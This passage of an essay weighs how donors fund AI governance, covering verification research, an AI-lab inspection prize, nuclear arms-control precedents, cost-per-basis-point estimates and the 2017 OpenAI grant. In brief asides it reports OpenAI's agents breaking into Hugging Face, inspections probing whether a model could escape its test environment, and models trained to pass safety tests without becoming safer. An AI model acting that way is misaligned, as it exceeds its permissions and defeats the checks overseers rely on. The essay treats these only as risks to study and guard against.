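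Events in July 2026 show why such expertise might be useful. The Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful model, Kimi K3, and some Americans concluded that their country had lost its lead. The Transformer newsletter article *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* pointed out that Xi had just given a speech about the risks of AI, including loss of control, and that China was reportedly considering restrictions on advanced models. Someone who followed Chinese policy closely would have seen some grounds for an agreement that a legislator who knew only about Kimi K3 might have thought hopeless. Still, a speech is weak evidence of what a government will accept.

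Grantees also need to coordinate with each other. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says dozens of organisations responded separately to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, duplicating work and sending contradictory messages. It also argues for protecting Britain's AI Security Institute, which has lost political support. Founders Pledge is arguing for its own grants, but keeping a working institute open is probably easier than persuading a government to build a new one.

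### Research on verification

Verification means using technical or legal methods to check that a party is keeping an agreement. Some of it is already feasible, because large data centres are hard to hide and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Gan notes in the paper on dividing up computing power that it is harder to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. A pause that still allows safety research depends on telling the two apart.

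One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret. Producing such a proof used to take vastly more computing than producing the answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, several groups have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and real-time proofs for the most advanced models look increasingly plausible. Other groups hope to prove how much computing power a developer used in training, which would matter more for an agreement to pause. A simpler approach is to have someone else repeat part of the computation and compare the results.

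These methods would address the worry about secrets that Gan's model omits, because an inspector would learn only whether the rule had been kept. But they cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. An agreement would still need satellites, records of chip sales, informers and intelligence agencies to find one, and donors can supply few of these.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the US government to speed up this research. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they think the government couldn't do it well without preparation if it had to. They also want to extend America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. In Gan's model, a longer lead makes an agreement easier to keep. However, China might see an effort to extend that lead as a reason not to sign one.

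### Inspections and a prize for starting them

Private money already pays for some outside scrutiny of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The investigation came after the break-in and depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

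Routine checks are less developed. According to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concluded that outsiders cannot yet reliably confirm whether the leading companies' safety claims are true. Its proposals include a system for accrediting auditors and a body to audit the auditors. Donors could pay for the design of both.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's inspection prize is meant to get AI companies to check each other before they release a model. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes three roles. An independent organisation with auditing experience starts and runs the inspection in the public interest. It hires a second AI company as a contractor, which contributes experts and computing power. The inspected company agrees to let them in. The inspectors look for weaknesses that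 could let someone steal a model or let the model escape its test environment.

Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for the prize, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If others gave $10 million, the prize would reach its maximum of $20 million. The prize has no deadline, and the fund will also consider grants for organisations preparing an inspection. By November 1, 2026, no winner had been announced.

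*ai safety prizes*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that prizes work well when the winner is hard to predict and success is easy to verify. The inspection prize only partly meets these conditions. Few organisations are qualified to run such an inspection, so a funder could pay one of them in advance, and a thorough inspection is hard to tell from a superficial one. But the prize costs little if no inspection takes place, and it gives auditors a reason to keep asking companies that have refused inspection before.

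The main obstacle is getting developers to consent to inspection. Even $20 million means little to a company that spends many times as much on computing every day, and a rival's engineers may learn more than the company wants them to. The most careful developers are probably the most willing to take part. If security is a weakest-link good, inspections matter most at the least careful developers, which the prize is least likely to attract.

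*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) compares models of inspection from arms control and finds that adversaries rely heavily on inspections by established institutions. It recommends starting with government inspections of companies while building international institutions for later. The comparison is only suggestive because it came out of a short online research event, but it gives some reason to doubt that companies in rival countries will inspect each other soon.

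### What private money did about nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control offers the longest record of donors trying to influence relations between rival powers. In July 1957, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union, to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences continued, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

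Eaton's money plausibly led scientists from both sides to meet years earlier and more often than they otherwise would have. In 1962, Pugwash participants proposed sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. The Americans wanted inspectors as well, and the 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. The two governments would probably have signed a similar treaty without Pugwash, because they already had strong reasons to ban tests in the atmosphere, including public anger about fallout and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis.

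There is a stronger case that private funding influenced policy in 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, had funded research at Harvard on what might happen to those weapons. On November 19, the foundation's president and several researchers, including the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter, met Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Six days later, the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a plan to help secure and dismantle the weapons. Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million on the plan, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their soil.

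Nunn already knew about the danger, and he and Representative Les Aspin had proposed a larger aid package earlier that month but had to withdraw it. The research probably helped them return quickly with a plan that other senators would accept. Without it, the United States would very likely still have acted, but perhaps months later, and weapons or material could have gone missing in the meantime. Public money paid for nearly everything that followed the timely advice Carnegie had funded.

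In September 2006, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity founded by Sam Nunn and the broadcaster Ted Turner, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million of Warren Buffett's money to create a reserve of reactor fuel. A country that could count on the reserve would have less reason to enrich its own uranium, a technology that can also produce material for bombs. The offer required governments to contribute another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates did so, though the charity had to extend its deadline. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010, and the fuel was delivered to Kazakhstan in 2019.

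Buffett's condition plausibly caused this particular bank to exist, because it gave governments a sum to match and a deadline. But officials had discussed such reserves for years, and Russia set up its own at about the same time, so states would probably have provided some kind of reserve without him. It is unclear whether the bank reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. In its first five years, no country drew fuel from it, and Iran went on enriching uranium. An unused reserve may still reassure people, but it is hard to name a country that changed its plans because of this one.

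The fourth case is the MacArthur Foundation, which had been supplying close to half of all private funding for nuclear policy when it announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In 2015 it had begun a programme to reduce the world's stocks of material usable in weapons. An evaluation it commissioned and published found that grantees had done useful work, but found no clear path to the programme's main goal. MacArthur's money plausibly kept experts employed and unofficial channels open while official relations got worse, but it could not make Russia and the United States want to reduce their stocks. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and there is little reason to think more grants would have prevented this.

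MacArthur's exit also did harm, because a field that depends on one donor for half its private money can quickly lose expertise that took years to build. Coefficient Giving holds a similar position in AI safety.

The cases here are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember Carnegie's meeting with Nunn than the many reports that no senator read. Across these cases, though, private money helped most when a government already wanted to act but lacked a plan, a contact or a first contribution.

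### Where official diplomacy stands

By that test, 2026 offers some openings. After a September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries planned another exchange by November. Such talks could lead to limits or inspections but do not themselves establish either.

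The US government's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked an official to set up an incident reporting system (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A domestic reporting system would also give American diplomats something to share with China.

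The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Dialogue's meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research and does not prescribe policy. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, which weakens the panel because it is meant to give all countries a shared set of facts.

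Governments pay for most scientific assessment of this kind. Britain funded the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Donors can pay for supporting work, such as staff for unpaid panel members, translation, or briefings for diplomats from countries with no AI experts of their own. When every government accepts the same summary, they all benefit from its quality, so a modest grant that improves it could help many countries at once. But a government that has already rejected the panel may ignore even an excellent summary.

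A third effort connects the government institutes that test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union launched their network in November 2024, and the members have since run joint tests to make their methods comparable. In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name, and it now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. China is not a member. The network can help allies trust each other's tests, but it would not be enough to support an agreement between rivals.

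### Whether only governments can coordinate

Sceptics of this spending argue that international coordination is a job for governments, since a foundation cannot ratify a treaty, send inspectors into a military data centre or punish a country that cheats. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks even governments are unlikely to reach the higher forms of global agreement. If he is right, donors are paying to prepare for negotiations that will probably not happen.

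In 1986, the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons but the United States had not, and American officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban. That summer, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental charity, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Its seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Private citizens had shown that the Soviet government would allow monitoring on its own territory. In December 1987, the two governments signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites.

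Private groups can propose inspections without committing a government. If an official's proposal is refused, their government's position is weakened, but a scientist who is refused has lost only the time and money spent on the trip. Donors can also pay for work years before it is urgent. This matters because, in Gan's model, a pause might last only a year or two before inspections become too expensive, which would leave no time to invent cheaper ones after it began.

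But the seismologists succeeded partly because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a test ban and stood to gain by admitting them. The missile treaty also had much larger causes than a few instruments in Kazakhstan. A Chinese or American leader who saw advanced AI as the key to military power would have no such reason to let foreign scientists near a data centre, and nothing a donor could offer would change their mind. Funding this kind of work can therefore help when two governments want an agreement but don't yet know how to check it, but not when the obstacle is a government's unwillingness. It is difficult to know in advance which of these situations a grant is addressing.

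Governments also have to deal with the countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to Barrett, it worked because its members restricted trade with countries that refused to join, which removed the advantage of free riding once enough countries had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, and more than 150 others could benefit without making cuts. Anomaly adds that Montreal was much easier because cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals existed.

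Donors could pay lawyers to draft trade rules for AI chips, but they could not enforce those rules by stopping shipments at a border. They could also pay researchers to find safer methods of building AI that cost developers little.

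## How donors estimate the return on a grant

A donor who has to choose between talks with Chinese scientists, research on inspections and a campaign for a testing law can't compare them by counting meetings, papers and votes. Donors who want a common measure usually estimate the expected good done per dollar:

return = (reduction in risk × value at stake × counterfactual share) / cost

The reduction in risk is an average over all the ways the project could turn out, including failure. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point has an expected reduction of one basis point. The counterfactual share is the part of the project that would not have happened without this donor.

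The value at stake is what a catastrophe would destroy. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so for a donor who counts only them, reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth 800,000 lives. A donor who also counts future generations has no such figure. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, asked in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018) whether preventing an existential catastrophe is like preventing 7 billion early deaths or unimaginably more. He called this an even trickier version of a problem in which the allocation of all the money depends on one unknown number.

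If donors are only comparing projects that aim to reduce the risk of the same catastrophe, they can leave out the value at stake, because it is the same for each project. They can then compare the projects by dollars per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk reduced.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many donors begin by asking whether a problem is important, tractable and neglected. With suitable definitions, these are factors of the same return:

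good per dollar = (good from solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more spending) × (% increase in spending per dollar)

The formula multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness. If the risk is 5%, solving 1% of the problem would lower it by 5 basis points, which is the importance term. Tractability is the same elasticity that Jones uses in his spending rule. At his value of 0.01, a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.01% of the problem. Neglectedness is how much a grant would increase total spending. The thirteen funders expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so another $10 million would increase spending by 0.54%. It would then solve 0.0054% of the problem and lower the risk by 0.027 basis points, at a cost of about $370 million per basis point.

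This answer depends on how broadly the donor defines the problem. If AI governance counts as its own field, with spending of, say, $500 million a year, the same $10 million is a 2% increase and a basis point costs only $100 million, even though the project hasn't changed. Tractability should change with the definition too, but nobody has measured it, so a donor can easily make a project look better by defining its field more narrowly.

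### A $10 million policy institute

Donors can estimate the return on a particular grant by following the steps by which the money is supposed to work. Suppose a new policy institute needs $10 million to develop and promote a rule that would make developers test their models for dangerous abilities. The donor guesses three numbers: the chance that the rule passes with the institute but would have failed without it (2%), the risk of catastrophe without the rule (5%), and the share of that risk the rule would remove (1%, lowering the risk from 5% to 4.95%).

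2% × 1% × 5% = 1 in 100,000

A $10 million grant that reduces risk by a tenth of a basis point costs $100 million per basis point. If another donor would have provided half the money, the counterfactual share is 50% and the cost doubles to $200 million per basis point.

Other people could reasonably make quite different guesses.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grant decides the outcome | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
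| Cut in the risk if the rule passes | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Risk without the rule | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected reduction in risk | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Cost of one basis point | $50 billion | $100 million | $2 million |
| Cost per life, counting only living people | $62,500 | $125 | $2.50 |

The high estimate is 25,000 times the low one because each is the product of three guesses. The two estimates differ by a factor of 50 on two of the guesses and by a factor of 10 on the third.

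A donor who can't decide between the columns should average them, weighting each by its chance of being right, rather than use the middle one. If each column is equally likely to be right, the expected reduction is about 1 in 5,900, which is 17 times the central estimate, and 98% of it comes from the high column. Even a 2% chance that the high column is right adds as much to the expected reduction as the whole central estimate. An optimistic scenario that the donor hardly believes in can therefore justify almost any grant, unless the donor gives the same attention to scenarios in which the grant does harm.

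### When the rule might make things worse

The table leaves out the possibility that a testing rule could increase the risk. The rule might slow down careful developers while careless ones abroad catch up. Legislators might think they have dealt with the problem and so not pass a better law later. Developers might also train their models to pass the test without making them safer.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rule lowers the risk by 1%, as in the central case, and a 20% chance that it raises the risk by 2%. The average effect is then a cut of 0.4%:

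(80% × 1%) − (20% × 2%) = 0.4%

The grant's expected reduction in risk falls to 1 in 250,000, and reducing risk by one basis point costs $250 million instead of $100 million. If the chance of harm is one in three, the grant's expected effect is zero. If the chance is any higher, the grant is expected to increase risk, and the donor would do better not to make it.

Mistaking a harmful rule for a useful one is worse than an error in the other inputs, because the grant then does more damage the better the institute is at its job. A donor who overestimates the institute's chance of success tenfold pays ten times too much, but still for a real benefit.

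### The price of a basis point

Once donors have estimated a grant's return, they need to know whether it is high enough to justify the grant. Funders often set a "bar", the lowest return at which they will still give.

One way to set the bar for a grant is to estimate how much good the funder's last dollar would do, meaning the dollar spent on the least valuable grant it would ever make. Money saved by refusing a proposal will eventually go to that grant, so the proposal is worth funding if it does more good per dollar. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, discussed this approach in January 2021 in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She and her colleagues had looked for work that could absorb a great deal of money, and settled on research that would speed up the response to new pathogens. She estimated that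 this would cost about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of reduction in risk.

Cotra considered this figure conservative and thought AI work was more cost-effective at the time. But she expected the returns on AI work to diminish as the funder spent more on it, so that the last dollar spent on AI would do less good than a dollar spent on biosecurity, even though AI was probably the bigger problem. This was her reason for funding both.

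Later that year, Linch Zhang, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum the same question in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021). Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million for a basis point if the estimate was robust, and leaned towards paying $300 million when a grant could not wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding the work itself but would pay for research and early-stage projects. Well above $10 billion, Zhang would not fund it.

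Zhang reached these prices partly by working backwards from one unnamed project that people had recently come to think worth funding. A friend got similar, slightly lower figures by dividing all the available money by all the remaining risk and adjusting for diminishing returns. Both methods estimate what a funder with a certain amount of money might be willing to pay to reduce risk by a basis point, but they give no evidence that a grant can achieve that reduction at that price.

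*Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism* collected other people's answers and found them clustered around $1 billion. Many of the answers came from comments under the same posts, where people could see each other's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the estimates were off the cuff, and that if others relied on them, one person's guess could start to look like a consensus. By then Zhang suspected that reducing the risk was more expensive than the original figures implied.

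### Coefficient's lower threshold

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, publishes a numerical threshold for its global health and wellbeing grants, which are a different kind of work from AI governance. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced in July 2026 that this threshold would fall from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar must do 1,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, this means saving a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, compared with every $50 under the old threshold.

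The new threshold does not cover AI grants. When Coefficient Giving described its AI work in September, it referred to grants "clearly above our bar" without publishing a number for that bar.

A donor can still apply the health threshold to AI. If the average person has 40 years of healthy life left, reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 32 million healthy years in expectation. At $100 per year, a funder could pay up to $3.2 billion for that reduction. The policy institute's cost per basis point is well below this limit on the central guesses, at $100 million, and far above it on the low ones, at $50 billion.

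| Price of one basis point | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Zhang's comfortable price, 2021; also the central estimate for the institute |
| $300 million | Zhang's price for urgent grants, 2021 |
| About $1 billion | Typical answer in the *Thresholds* collection |
| $3.2 billion | Coefficient's 2026 health threshold, applied to living people only |
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy's conservative last-dollar estimate, 2021 |

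The prices in the table differ by a factor of 200, and the people who gave them do not all define catastrophe the same way. Zhang, for instance, includes any event that permanently destroys more than half of the future's potential value, so a lasting dictatorship could count even if everyone survived.

Thresholds also change with the amount of money available. Coefficient Giving raised its health threshold to about 2,100x in 2023, after its assets fell, then lowered it slightly to 2,000x as they recovered. It halved the threshold in 2026, mainly because it expected to give much more, but warned that the assets behind that expectation were extremely volatile. A funder may therefore reject a proposal one year and accept it the next, even if neither the proposal nor the danger has changed.

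After FTX collapsed and Facebook's parent company lost much of its value, Open Philanthropy raised its threshold for longtermist grants, including those for AI. It set the new threshold by ranking past grants and choosing a cutoff it could afford. It estimated that about 55% of the money it had given in the previous 18 months would still have qualified, according to Karnofsky's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023).

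### Why advocacy is hard to measure

Even after the institute gets its $10 million, the outcome won't tell the donor whether the 2% estimate was right. If the rule passes, it might have passed without the grant. If the rule fails, the estimate could still have been right, because a 2% chance usually fails.

The political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt think this problem has no technical solution. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), they compare two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and publicity, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Advocates of limits on carbon emissions also had money, business allies and a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggest the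 difference may have been mostly luck. An evaluator who studied only the health campaign might have concluded that its methods worked.

Donors can't track a political cause the way a clinic counts its patients every day, because the cause may make no progress for decades and then succeed in a month. Opponents also adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show public support, but it lost most of its effect once every group did it. A foundation can't test a campaign in one place and then copy it everywhere, as it might with a vaccination programme.

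Funders often ask advocates for interim goals, such as a number of co-sponsors or a small first law, but these can mislead. Teles and Schmitt point out that a modest law may exhaust the campaigners and satisfy the politicians, and that an early victory may mobilize opponents. They recommend judging a whole portfolio of grants over as long a period as possible, and asking whether a law survives after it passes. They also suggest evaluating the advocates instead of each campaign, by looking at whether they adapt quickly and whether decision-makers listen to them. An evaluator needs to know the politics well to judge this, and to discount what advocates say about their own importance.

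*Assessing Advocacy*, a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, disputes the view that advocacy is too fluid for objective evidence. It offers a checklist of nine conditions, including strong champions and good timing, for comparing campaigns before funding them. The checklist can stop a funder from backing a bill that no legislator wants, but it can't show afterwards whether a bill would have passed without the grant.

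If each campaign has an independent 5% chance of success, a funder with ten of them has a 60% chance of winning none, so a record with no wins is weak evidence of poor judgement. With 50 campaigns the chance of winning none falls to 8%, but no one has 50 independent attempts at regulating advanced AI. The most important American attempts so far have been a few state bills, and each influenced the next.

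### Three state bills

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their negligence led to a disaster. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it could give people a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models.

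A donor who evaluated the campaign the next morning would have recorded a failure. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. It omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and compulsory audits.

There is a good case that the failed campaign for SB 1047 helped SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped SB 53. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security Project Action, also sponsored SB 53. Legislators had also already spent a year learning about the subject. If so, much of SB 53 was a return on the money spent on SB 1047.

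SB 53 may instead have passed because it required so little. Several leading developers already published safety policies, and European rules were about to require similar information from them. If so, the law mostly made existing promises enforceable, which is useful but worth much less than changing how companies build AI. A donor might then estimate a high probability that the campaign mattered but a small effect of the law on the risk. Multiplying the two could give a lower return than funding a campaign for a stronger law that is unlikely to pass.

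New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's advocates can fairly claim to have won a law in a second large state. But companies already had to comply with something similar in California, which made the New York law easier to accept and probably means it changed less.

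The bills also provoked opposition. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million behind it. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. Companies with so much at stake would probably have organised eventually without these bills. But if the bills brought the opposition forward by a year or two, a full evaluation has to subtract the value of whatever that opposition prevented elsewhere.

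Dividing the credit is another problem. Suppose five groups supported a law and it would have failed without any one of them. Each group's counterfactual impact is then the whole law, so their five donors could each claim all of it. If any four of the groups would have been enough, each donor's counterfactual impact is zero, because no single group was needed. The Shapley value avoids both results by averaging each group's contribution over every order in which the groups could have joined. In both examples, each group gets a fifth of the credit.

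The Shapley value is useful for totaling what a whole field has achieved, because the groups' shares of credit for a law always add up to one law. A donor deciding whether to support a fifth group still needs to estimate the counterfactual, which is what that group would add given what the other four are doing. Neither calculation can be more accurate than the donor's guess about which groups the law needed, and legislators seldom say why they voted as they did.

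### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Donors can agree on whether most grants help or harm, even when they dispute the size of the effect, but Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is an exception. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and the resulting influence on safety, and less from the research it funded.

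OpenAI later became one of the companies racing to build advanced AI, a race many safety donors now want to slow down. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022, which led its rivals to speed up. If the grant helped OpenAI grow, recruit staff or gain the trust of people worried about safety, it may have brought dangerous systems closer, which would make it one of the most harmful grants in the field's history.

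OpenAI might have taken the same path without Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. It received about $130 million in donations in total, so Open Philanthropy provided less than a quarter, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. A laboratory with wealthy founders and famous researchers could probably have raised the $30 million elsewhere. If so, the money itself made little difference, good or bad, and the board seat was nearly all that Open Philanthropy bought.

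It's hard to say what the seat was worth. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. One of the directors who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. This suggests that a board with outsiders on it could challenge the company's leadership but could not prevent its decision from being reversed.

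The grant had other effects that nobody would have put in an estimate in 2017. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Some donors see Anthropic as a more careful developer, and others see it as one more company in the race. The nonprofit that received the grant is now the OpenAI Foundation, and its expected giving for AI safety in 2026 alone is more than eight times what Open Philanthropy gave it.

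Suppose an evaluator in 2017 had considered only two effects of the grant: a 5% chance that influence on OpenAI would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1%, and a 4% chance that the grant would speed up the race enough to raise the risk by 1%. The grant would have a net expected benefit. If the second chance were 6% instead, the grant would have a net expected harm of the same size. No one could have distinguished a 4% chance from a 6% chance in 2017, and this is still true.

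The institute's estimate was 25,000 times higher with one set of guesses than with another, but it was positive with both. The OpenAI estimate involves subtracting one uncertain number from another of about the same size, so small errors can change the result from positive to negative, or the reverse. Most grants to people who work in or close to AI companies have this problem to some degree. A grant for training regulators has much less of it, because it is hard to see how knowledgeable officials would speed up a race.

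### Whether such small numbers are any use

Critics object that these figures are guesses about probabilities too small for anyone to judge. A weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days when they forecast a 10% chance, but nobody can do the same for a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of an event that happens once at most. Multiplying three guesses produces another guess, and its apparent precision may hide how little the donor knows.

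The objection is strongest when the stakes are enormous. Cotra said that longtermists may think the future matters 10 to 30 orders of magnitude more than the present. On that view, a grant could have one-billionth of its estimated effect and still look better than helping people today. No evidence about the grant could change the conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust it. Open Philanthropy did not put all its money behind this view. Cotra said that a funder that did so might never see its impact, could not easily learn from its mistakes, and would have difficulty showing what it had caused.

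GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that the programmes it recommended to Coefficient Giving saved more than 100,000 lives for somewhat over $1 billion, or very roughly $10,000 each. The policy institute would save a life for $125 on the central guesses and for $62,500 on the low ones. A donor who counts only living people and believes the low guesses should therefore fund vaccines and mosquito nets instead.

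Defenders of the estimates reply that a donor has to choose something, and that rough numbers can still rank the options. Ranking works best for similar grants, because the guesses they share cancel out. Suppose a second institute promoting the same testing rule needs $4 million for a 1.5% chance of deciding the outcome, while the first needs $10 million for a 2% chance. The second offers almost twice the return per dollar, whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 10% and however much the rule would reduce it, provided the rule does more good than harm.

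Dissimilar grants are harder to rank. Suppose a donor is comparing an institute with a research project on inspections, and each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are unrelated and the donor has no other information, a grant that looks twice as good is better only about 58% of the time. One that looks ten times as good is better about 76% of the time, and one that looks a hundred times as good about 92% of the time. A twofold advantage between different kinds of work therefore identifies the better grant only slightly more reliably than a coin toss, and a donor might as well fund both.

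Choosing the grant with the highest estimate also creates a bias called the optimizer's curse. If ten grants are equally good and their estimates have errors of the same size as before, the top-ranked one will typically look about 35 times better than it is, because its estimate has the largest upward error. Donors should lower the highest estimates, with the largest reductions where the evidence is weakest.

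Open Philanthropy, the funder with the most experience, relied on judgement. Karnofsky thought the best method in theory would be to estimate how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe per dollar. He had tried this and seen others try, but never believed or understood the results well enough to act on them when they conflicted with his more informal conclusions. Open Philanthropy instead had its staff rank past grants using rough estimates and intuition. Cotra observed that its longtermist staff used numbers far less than colleagues who worked on present-day problems. The longtermist staff were often trying to find anyone at all to work on a neglected question, while their colleagues could choose from lists of hundreds of causes.

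Nobody can check intuition or arithmetic against catastrophes that did not happen, so intuition has no better record here than arithmetic. Writing down the guesses at least lets other people find the one they disagree with. It can also expose a hopeless proposal. A project that would cost $30 billion per basis point even on the most generous guesses its supporters can defend fails every threshold in the table.

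These estimates are so uncertain that they support only modest rankings. A donor can rank grants that work in the same way and differ mainly in cost and chance of success. Between different kinds of work, only very large differences in estimated return mean much. A grant that few people expect to do harm is preferable to one with a somewhat higher estimate if people disagree about whether the second would help or harm. Donors cannot use these rankings to decide whether AI governance does more good than global health. That comparison depends on guesses about the size of the risk and the value of future lives, which cancel out when a donor compares two AI governance grants but not when comparing AI governance with global health.

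Donors can also improve some of these guesses more easily than others. A few weeks of conversations with legislators, their staff and a bill's opponents could well show whether an institute's chance of deciding a vote is nearer 0.2% or 10%, a difference that alone changes the estimated return by a factor of 50. A foundation is unlikely to find out whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 10%, however much it investigates.

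## How grant decisions are made

Estimates of a grant's return can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a donor's results depend heavily on whose judgement they trust. At Coefficient Giving, the employee who knows a subject best has most of the say. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money among a dozen outside evaluators, who can each back projects the others dislike. Some smaller funders give one person a budget to spend without asking first.

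### Hits-based giving

Coefficient's approach goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy, as the organisation was then called. He suggested that philanthropy is a "hits business", like venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths does as much good, on average, as one certain to prevent 500. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

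Karnofsky's examples of hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution in farming, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that people remember successes like these and forget the failures. Soon afterwards, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would do a study to count the hits.

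Karnofsky thought that a compromise among many people would usually be reasonable but seldom extraordinary, so he wanted as few decision-makers as possible. In 2016 every grant still needed approval from both him and Cari Tuna. He eventually wanted the staff member who knew each subject best to make the decisions about it. That person would have to answer hard questions but would not have to convince everyone.

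He also accepted that this person would often be friends with the applicants and advisers, because experts in a small field know each other. If he had barred friends from giving advice, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most. Instead, staff had to disclose their connections, look for the best arguments against a grant, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant.

The comparison with venture capital is weaker for AI governance. An investor can lose only the money invested, but a policy grant can make the world worse. Karnofsky advised funders to consider the worst plausible outcome and to investigate more carefully when it was bad. A year later, Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, and people still disagree about whether that grant did harm.

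### Faster decisions at Coefficient Giving

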